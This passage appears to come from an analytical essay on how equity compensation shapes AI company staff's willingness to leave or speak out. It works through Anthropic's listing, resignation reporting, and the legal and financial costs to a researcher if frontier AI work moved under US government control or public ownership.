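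In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the automation of AI development, which might reduce the value of their equity. OpenAI and Anthropic alone have about 9,300 employees, so the signers would be about one in seven of that staff even if they all worked at those two companies. By contrast, more than nine in ten of OpenAI's staff signed a letter in November 2023 that would help protect the value of their equity.

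That difference is what we would expect if equity discourages protest, but the letters differed in other ways. The 2023 letter was about a crisis at one company in which everyone there might have lost their jobs. The 2026 letter was about a disputed policy question, and many people who didn't sign may have thought a slowdown was a bad idea.

### Anthropic's first weeks as a listed company

On the day Anthropic listed, Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that the company's newly rich staff would leave. By early December the press had reported no wave of resignations, and nobody had published a count.

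A few weeks is too short to tell whether the listing increased departures. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, and at the 11% yearly departure rate implied by its earlier retention figures, about 25 people would have left between November 19 and December 5 anyway. If the listing had doubled the rate, another 25 would have left. Anthropic would notice that increase, but an outsider watching social media probably wouldn't.

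Most of the shares also remain locked. Employees can leave before the lock-up ends, but someone who wants to buy a house or start a company may prefer to keep her salary until she has the cash. She may also have RSUs due to vest in the meantime. If people wait three to five months, as the Chinese study suggests, many departures caused by the listing would come in 2027.

Anthropic's seven founders have already sold some shares, and all seven filed to sell a total of $1.96 billion of stock, according to *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (Tangermann, 2026). Dario and Daniela Amodei still run the company, so even a very large sale doesn't mean the seller is about to leave.

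Anthropic's leaders were thinking about the effect of money on staff before the listing. Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons, according to one unnamed source in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Two former employees told Axios that the interview question about the stock falling to zero was a recent addition, though posts on Blind show that candidates heard it in 2025. The company also doesn't negotiate its offers, which may put off some candidates who care most about pay. But some candidates spend thousands of dollars on interview coaching, and a good coach would tell them how to answer the question about the stock.

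Newer staff may not leave sooner, even if Amodei's worry is correct, because they have the most equity still to vest. Someone who came for the money has a strong reason to stay for now. An early employee who cares deeply about safety may have far less left to earn and be freer to go. The people who stay in the first years after the listing could therefore include many of those Amodei was worried about.

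Departures might also rise for reasons unrelated to shares. Nolan (2026) spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with Anthropic for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. They said the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. On the day of the listing, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters. A company spokesperson said Anthropic remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". If many people leave next year, some will have been waiting for cash and others will have lost faith in the company, so a simple count of departures won't separate the two groups.

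### What resignation stories leave out

Journalists mostly hear about people who speak publicly. In February 2026, CNN (2026) described a wave of researchers and executives who gave public warnings as they left, including the former head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, who said that "the world is in peril". Most people who leave an AI company issue no public warning, and reports of departures don't include those who stay because of their equity.

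Equity terms that discourage staff from leaving or speaking out can make a company look as if it has few critics. Suppose that 100 people at each of two companies think their employer is reckless. At the first, the terms are mild, so 20 of them leave and ten speak publicly. At the second, the terms are much harsher, so four leave and one speaks publicly. Someone who counted news stories would conclude that the second company had a tenth as many critics as the first, when both had 100.

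Kokotajlo said in an article carried by NZ Herald that several current OpenAI staff endorsed the June 2024 "right to warn" letter anonymously because they feared retaliation. They had more reason to stay anonymous than Kokotajlo, who had already left the company.

People who resign also don't always leave the field. Leike, Wu, Todor Markov and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, all went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024, though Wu has since left Anthropic too. They may have thought Anthropic was more careful. But investors valued Anthropic at about $18 billion in early 2024, and at its listing price it was worth about $1.5 trillion, according to Tangermann, or $1.1 trillion counting only the shares then outstanding. Even allowing for the new shares issued in between, someone who moved for reasons of conscience and kept their equity could have made a fortune. They probably didn't foresee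 how much, but the move can't show that they would have taken a university job at a tenth of the pay.

People's stated reasons for leaving are hard to check. A researcher who leaves for a better offer may cite safety, while one who leaves over safety may cite time with her family to avoid a fight. Most probably have several reasons and may not know which one decided it. Forfeiting a large sum is better evidence than a statement because it is expensive to fake, but we would also need to know the person's savings and what the next employer offered.

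Better records would help to correct these problems:

- Vesting and departure dates for every employee, without names, would show whether people wait for a payment before leaving.
- Information on leavers' next jobs and any make-whole grants would separate those who moved to a rival from those who left the field or stopped working.
- Copies of exit agreements, with the number of people who signed or refused, would show how many former employees might be unable to speak.
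- Confidential surveys run by an outside organisation could ask current staff whether they would leave, refuse work or speak publicly if all their equity were already theirs.

Companies already hold most of the first three kinds of record. A US-listed company must describe its workforce where that matters to investors, but it doesn't have to publish a departure rate, let alone one for its researchers. Its directors and top officers must report their share trades, which let the press add up the founders' sales, but nobody outside the company can add up a research team's sales.

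OpenAI could test the prediction by comparing recruits who joined under its six-month cliff with those who joined after the cliff ended. If the cliff had been holding people, few of the first group would have left in their fifth month and more in their seventh. Departures in the second group should be spread more evenly. The comparison would include people who never explained their decision, and OpenAI could publish the totals without identifying anyone.

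## Working out what changes if the work moves under government control

Suppose the US government starts a secret national AI project and wants the researcher with 100,000 RSUs to work on it. She is two years into her grant, so she has 50,000 vested units worth $4 million and would lose $3.47 million by leaving her company. If she refuses to join the project, she could lose all or none of the $3.47 million, depending on who would employ her on the project and who owns the company.

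There is no public example of a frontier AI company's work moving under government control, so part of the answer must be inferred from ordinary contracts. Statutes and court rulings settle other parts, and two recent schemes for bringing technology staff into federal service are useful precedents.

In every case, the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of their other work, but it excludes contracts of employment. The president could therefore use it to put pressure on the company, but not to make the researcher work.

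### She stays on the company's payroll

In the first arrangement, the company takes a government contract and puts a team with security clearances in a guarded building. The researcher's RSUs vest as before, because vesting depends on her being employed, not on which project she works on.

If she refuses and the company moves her to other work, she loses nothing at first. She might later miss a $2 million refresher grant that colleagues on the project receive, and missing it would cost her $1.58 million. If she resigns or the company dismisses her, she loses the full $3.47 million. With a 30% chance of dismissal and a 70% chance of a transfer that costs her nothing, her expected loss is about $1.04 million.

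Google has precedents for both outcomes. In 2018, nine of its engineers refused to build a security feature needed for classified contracts, and Google postponed the feature. In 2024, it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against its cloud contract with the Israeli government. Google said it dismissed them for disrupting work, so the two cases suggest that declining a task is safer than occupying an office. Declining may be riskier for an engineer who does it alone, because one engineer is easier to replace than nine.

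Three definitions in her contract could change what she loses:

- Cause, or serious misconduct, often includes refusing a lawful instruction.
- Good reason lets her resign and still receive what the contract promises to someone dismissed without cause. It usually covers a large pay cut, a demotion or a move of more than about 50 miles. She normally has 90 days to complain, and the company then has 30 days to put things right.
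- Acceleration can be single-trigger, in which case her equity vests when someone buys the company, or double-trigger, in which case she must also lose her job without cause or resign for good reason soon afterwards.

The few staff with an acceleration clause would rarely benefit, because these clauses usually require a sale of the company, and a government contract is not a sale. Some senior recruits negotiate acceleration that doesn't require one. If the researcher's contract vested the next year's units when she was dismissed without cause, she would receive $2 million at once, and refusing would cost her $1.47 million instead of $3.47 million. If the company could treat her refusal as cause for dismissal, she would still lose the full $3.47 million.

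Under typical wording, an order to move to a secret site in another state would probably count as "good reason" to resign, but a change in who uses the employee's models probably would not. A recruit who expects to object to military work could ask the company to exclude refusing that work from the definition of "cause" for dismissal.

Federal law gives some objectors a little more protection. Employers must try to accommodate sincere religious beliefs, including moral beliefs that someone holds as strongly as a religion, unless this would impose a substantial burden on the business. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not deny unemployment benefits to a Jehovah's Witness who quit when his employer moved him to making tank turrets. The researcher might therefore get a transfer by objecting to weapons, but not by objecting that the project is badly run.

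A researcher who isn't a US citizen may never get to choose whether to join the project, because the government normally gives security clearances only to citizens. If the company moves most of its research into the project, she could lose her job without having refused to join. If she has an H-1B work visa, she would then have up to 60 days to find another employer, change her immigration status or leave the country.

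### She becomes a federal employee

In the second arrangement, the government hires her directly, and her equity becomes a legal problem. Section 208 of the federal criminal code forbids government employees to take part in a matter that would directly and predictably affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful breach. An exemption usually lets employees take part if they hold no more than $15,000 of stock in a listed company that the matter affects, but she has more than 250 times that amount.

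Staff who move into government can keep shares in their old company if they stay out of any work that affects it. That could work for an engineer repairing a benefits website. On a national AI project, it seems fairly safe to infer that staying out would mean not doing the job, because almost every technical decision might affect the company that had trained the models or would compete with them.

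The government can waive the rule if it considers the holding too small to affect the employee's judgement. In 2025 the White House gave waivers to David Sacks, its adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, who had kept some investments in both fields. A waiver would be harder to justify for a researcher whose shares make up nearly all her wealth.

She would probably have to sell. The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which defers capital gains tax if she gets it before the sale and puts the money into Treasury securities or diversified funds within 60 days. She pays the tax when she sells those investments.

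The certificate is worth most to early staff. Suppose the researcher received half her vested shares when the price was $60 and half at today's $80. Her gain is $500,000, and she could defer about $119,000 in tax at the top federal rate of 23.8%. Someone who bought 100,000 shares years ago at $2.91 and sells at $83 could defer about $1.9 million. But the certificate doesn't cover the income tax due on RSUs when they vest.

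Staff may also be unable to sell their shares, for example during a lock-up or between a private company's share sales. The government could ask the company to buy the shares or lift the restriction, but no general rule requires the company to agree.

Her unvested units count as a financial interest too, and she forfeits them by resigning unless the company accelerates them. In 2002 the government's lawyers approved early vesting for a federal employee whose former company had also allowed it for people dividing property in a divorce. They have refused to approve stock options or separation payments that a former employer could choose to give or withhold. A company that wanted to help would therefore be safer with a policy that also covered people leaving for other reasons. It couldn't promise to rehire her with a large grant instead, because section 208 also covers an employee's arrangements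 with a future employer.

Her salary would also fall. Most federal salaries stop just under $200,000 a year, though agencies can get permission to pay more for critical posts. If her cash salary at the company was $400,000, she would give up at least $200,000 a year on top of the $3.47 million.

This reverses the usual effect of unvested equity. As long as her old job still exists, accepting the government job costs her $3.47 million more than refusing it. If she accepts and later quits, she loses only a federal salary, and she can live on the proceeds of her shares.

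The government job may not be secure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests frontier models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic. The department says it decided to go in a different direction while he was still being hired (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Someone who had forfeited millions to take such a post would have no claim to get them back.

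### How the Tech Force and Detachment 201 treated equity

The Trump administration has tried to avoid these losses by letting recruits keep their equity. Its US Tech Force, announced in December 2025, aimed to hire about 1,000 technologists for two-year jobs (Defense One, *After shedding thousands of feds, Trump admin's new 'Tech Force'*, 2025). It also recruits more than 100 managers from partner companies, including OpenAI and xAI. They take leave to become full-time federal employees and don't have to sell their stock (Nextgov/FCW, *Trump admin launches US Tech Force to recruit temporary workers*, 2025).

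Their unvested RSUs raised a separate question under Section 209 of the criminal code, which bars anyone except the government from paying federal employees for their government work. Both the payer and the recipient can go to prison for violating it. The Justice Department's *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209 to Continued Receipt* (March 2026) concluded that RSUs could generally keep vesting during one or two years of unpaid leave, because the company had granted them for other reasons before the government job came up.

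If the researcher went on leave for two years on these terms, all her remaining units would vest and she would lose none of the $4 million. However, the opinion is guidance for the executive branch, not a court ruling, and it covers a narrow case. The department assumed a large listed company, a fixed vesting schedule, a mid-level post without policy-making power, and no work on any matter affecting the employee's own company. It didn't consider the special problems of start-ups, so the opinion gives less certainty to staff of OpenAI, which is large but private.

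The department also warned that a new grant during government service could be illegal, and advised companies to make any discretionary grants before nominating someone. The researcher could keep her old units but might miss two years of refresher grants. At $2 million of new equity a year, those grants would be a large part of her pay.

Several ethics lawyers objected in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026). Richard Painter, who advised the White House on ethics under George W. Bush, said a person who advised the government on AI while holding AI stock would have been "a no-go" in his day. Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, told Fortune (2026) that his office would set up safeguards against such conflicts. His scheme could probably supply a manager to modernise an agency's software, but it doesn't fit a project to build frontier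 models, because the DOJ opinion depends on keeping recruits away from their own company's business.

The US Army's Detachment 201 requires much less time. In June 2025 the Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They included Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025) reports that pay at that rank would be roughly $10,000 a year, and that Sankar had sold $367.9 million of Palantir stock the year before. The Army didn't require the executives to withdraw from all defence business, but a spokesman said they would not decide what the Army bought.

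Three more executives joined in June 2026. Members must serve at least 112 hours a year, about 5% of a full-time job, and Sankar reportedly still has more than $200 million in Palantir stock and options (The Next Web, *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*). The Army now says members must withdraw from any matter that affects their financial interests. A watchdog group has asked the Defense Department's inspector general to investigate.

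Recruits keep most or all of their equity under both schemes, so neither shows whether researchers would give it up for public service. The government seems to have concluded that few would join if they had to.

### The state takes over the company

In the third arrangement, the government buys or seizes the company. A seizure would probably need a new law, because the Supreme Court stopped President Truman when he tried to take over the steel mills in 1952 without Congress's approval.

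The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property, which normally means paying its market value. Courts generally ignore any rise or fall in value that the government's project has caused. The researcher would receive about $4 million for her vested shares at today's price. At a listed company she could have sold them anyway, but at a private one the takeover might give her cash years before she could otherwise get it. Owners of a private company would probably dispute the price for a long time.

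Her payout for the unvested units is much less certain. If the government bought the company through an ordinary merger, her equity plan would apply. Plans commonly let the buyer keep the units in place, replace them with cash due on the original vesting dates, or cancel them. A double-trigger clause would protect her if the new owner dismissed her without cause.

If the government took only the laboratories, computers and models, she might have no claim at all. The closest precedent is Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States (1923). In the First World War, the government requisitioned a steelmaker's output, and a customer lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court refused compensation because the government had frustrated the contract without taking it. Government lawyers could make the same argument about RSUs in a company that still existed but had nothing left to sell.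 No court has decided whether that argument applies to employee equity.

State ownership also makes pay political. The US government took almost 80% of the insurer AIG in 2008, and the next spring AIG paid about $165 million in retention bonuses that it had promised earlier. After a public outcry, the House of Representatives voted to tax such bonuses at 90%. The tax never became law, but many of those who had received the most agreed to give the money back. The Treasury then capped cash salaries for top staff at the companies with the most aid, in most cases at $500,000. AI researchers haven't helped to cause a financial crisis, as AIG's staff had, but voters might still object to paying a state employee $2 million a year.

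### Proposals for public stakes

The government could also take a stake in a company and leave it in business. It did this at Intel in August 2025, when it received about 10% of the chipmaker in new shares in return for subsidies. Intel's staff kept their equity, but the new shares diluted it.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a far larger stake in June 2026. His Senate bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies with more than $200 million a year in AI revenue by making them issue new shares to the Treasury until it held 50% of each company. A company with a billion shares would issue another billion. If its total value stayed the same, a share worth $80 would fall to $40.

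The researcher's vested shares would then be worth $2 million, and leaving would cost her $1.74 million. Because both amounts would have halved, her score on the logarithmic scale would stay at 0.62. A colleague with the same grant who had sold her vested shares for $4 million would score only 0.36. Options with an exercise price of $40 would no longer be profitable to exercise.

The bill also covers future vesting. Each time the company delivered a share to an employee, it would have to issue another to the Treasury, even if it had granted the award years earlier. Staff equity would therefore never dilute the Treasury's half, and the other shareholders would bear its whole cost. Because the Treasury would bear half the cost of anything the company paid in cash, companies would have a good reason to replace equity with cash bonuses that vest, which would give staff no stake in the share price.

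A seven-member commission would vote the public's shares. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the commission could block decisions that hurt the public. The bill lists worker welfare and public safety among its goals, so the commission might oppose terms that punish staff for speaking out. AI researchers would find it hard to join, because commissioners must sell any stake in the companies, must not have worked for one in the previous two years, and can't take a job at one for five years after serving.

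The bill would require Google to separate its AI business from the rest of the company within 90 days. Google DeepMind's staff hold Alphabet stock, and the bill does not specify what would replace their unvested stock units.

The bill calls the transfer a tax, so it offers shareholders no compensation, and they would surely challenge it in court as a taking. The American Action Forum, a critic of the plan, points out that it would also override company rules on issuing shares. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), the bill is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no step after its referral to committee on June 18. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January.

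People with more influence over the outcome support smaller stakes. President Trump said in June that he would discuss federal stakes with AI companies. Sam Altman then suggested that each leading company give 5% of its equity to a US fund, according to a Financial Times report cited in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House by early July (PYMNTS, *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm*, 2026).

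The table compares what the researcher would lose by leaving in each case. It assumes that the company's total value doesn't change and that any stake comes from new shares.

| What happens to the equity | Vested units | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| State buys all shares, cancels unvested units | $4 million in cash | Nothing |
| State buys all shares, pays cash on the old vesting dates | $4 million in cash | $3.47 million |
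| State buys all shares, double-trigger clause applies | $4 million in cash | She gains $0.53 million |
| Public fund takes 50% | $2 million in shares | $1.74 million |
| Public fund takes 5% | $3.8 million in shares | $3.30 million |

She gains in the third row because she would receive $4 million at once instead of over two years, but only if the new owner dismissed her without cause or gave her good reason to resign. If her refusal counted as cause, she would lose $3.47 million instead, so with this clause, $4 million depends on how "cause" is defined.

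### Who would join, and who could refuse

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, with their companies tied to the government much as defence contractors are. That is close to the first arrangement, in which nobody has to take a pay cut. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal panel, called the shortage of skilled people the government's most conspicuous AI deficit. It proposed a civilian reserve whose members would serve at least 38 days a year and would also keep their private jobs and pay.

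Critics have doubted that people would join a government-run project, however much it paid. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, warning that it would make it harder for the company to compete for talent. About a dozen people resigned, and Google let the contract expire.

The Manhattan Project suggests that people can find it hard to leave a government project even when they hold no equity. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it on moral grounds before the bomb was finished. He later wrote that some colleagues who shared his doubts stayed out of scientific curiosity, and others because they feared for their careers. Researchers on a secret AI project would probably feel both the curiosity and the fear.

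In purely financial terms, staff are most free to refuse under direct federal employment. Before joining the government, the researcher can say no and keep her equity, provided her company still has work for her. After joining, she loses only her salary if she quits. An employee of a contractor, however, may lose $3.47 million by refusing, and if all the companies have joined one national project, no rival will be offering make-whole grants to new hires.

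The government can offer staff the most under state ownership. It could accelerate vesting for people who join, turn unvested units into cash, or grant new shares in a company it partly owns. As an ordinary employer, it can offer little beyond a capped salary, deferred tax and the chance to serve. Under a contract, the company attracts staff with its own equity, and the government pays for that indirectly.

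In all three cases, secrecy law could penalize staff for speaking out. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review as he had agreed to. The government did not claim in court that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take everything he had earned from the book. A researcher with access to classified work would also have to sign a lifelong secrecy agreement, and could go to prison for revealing that work.
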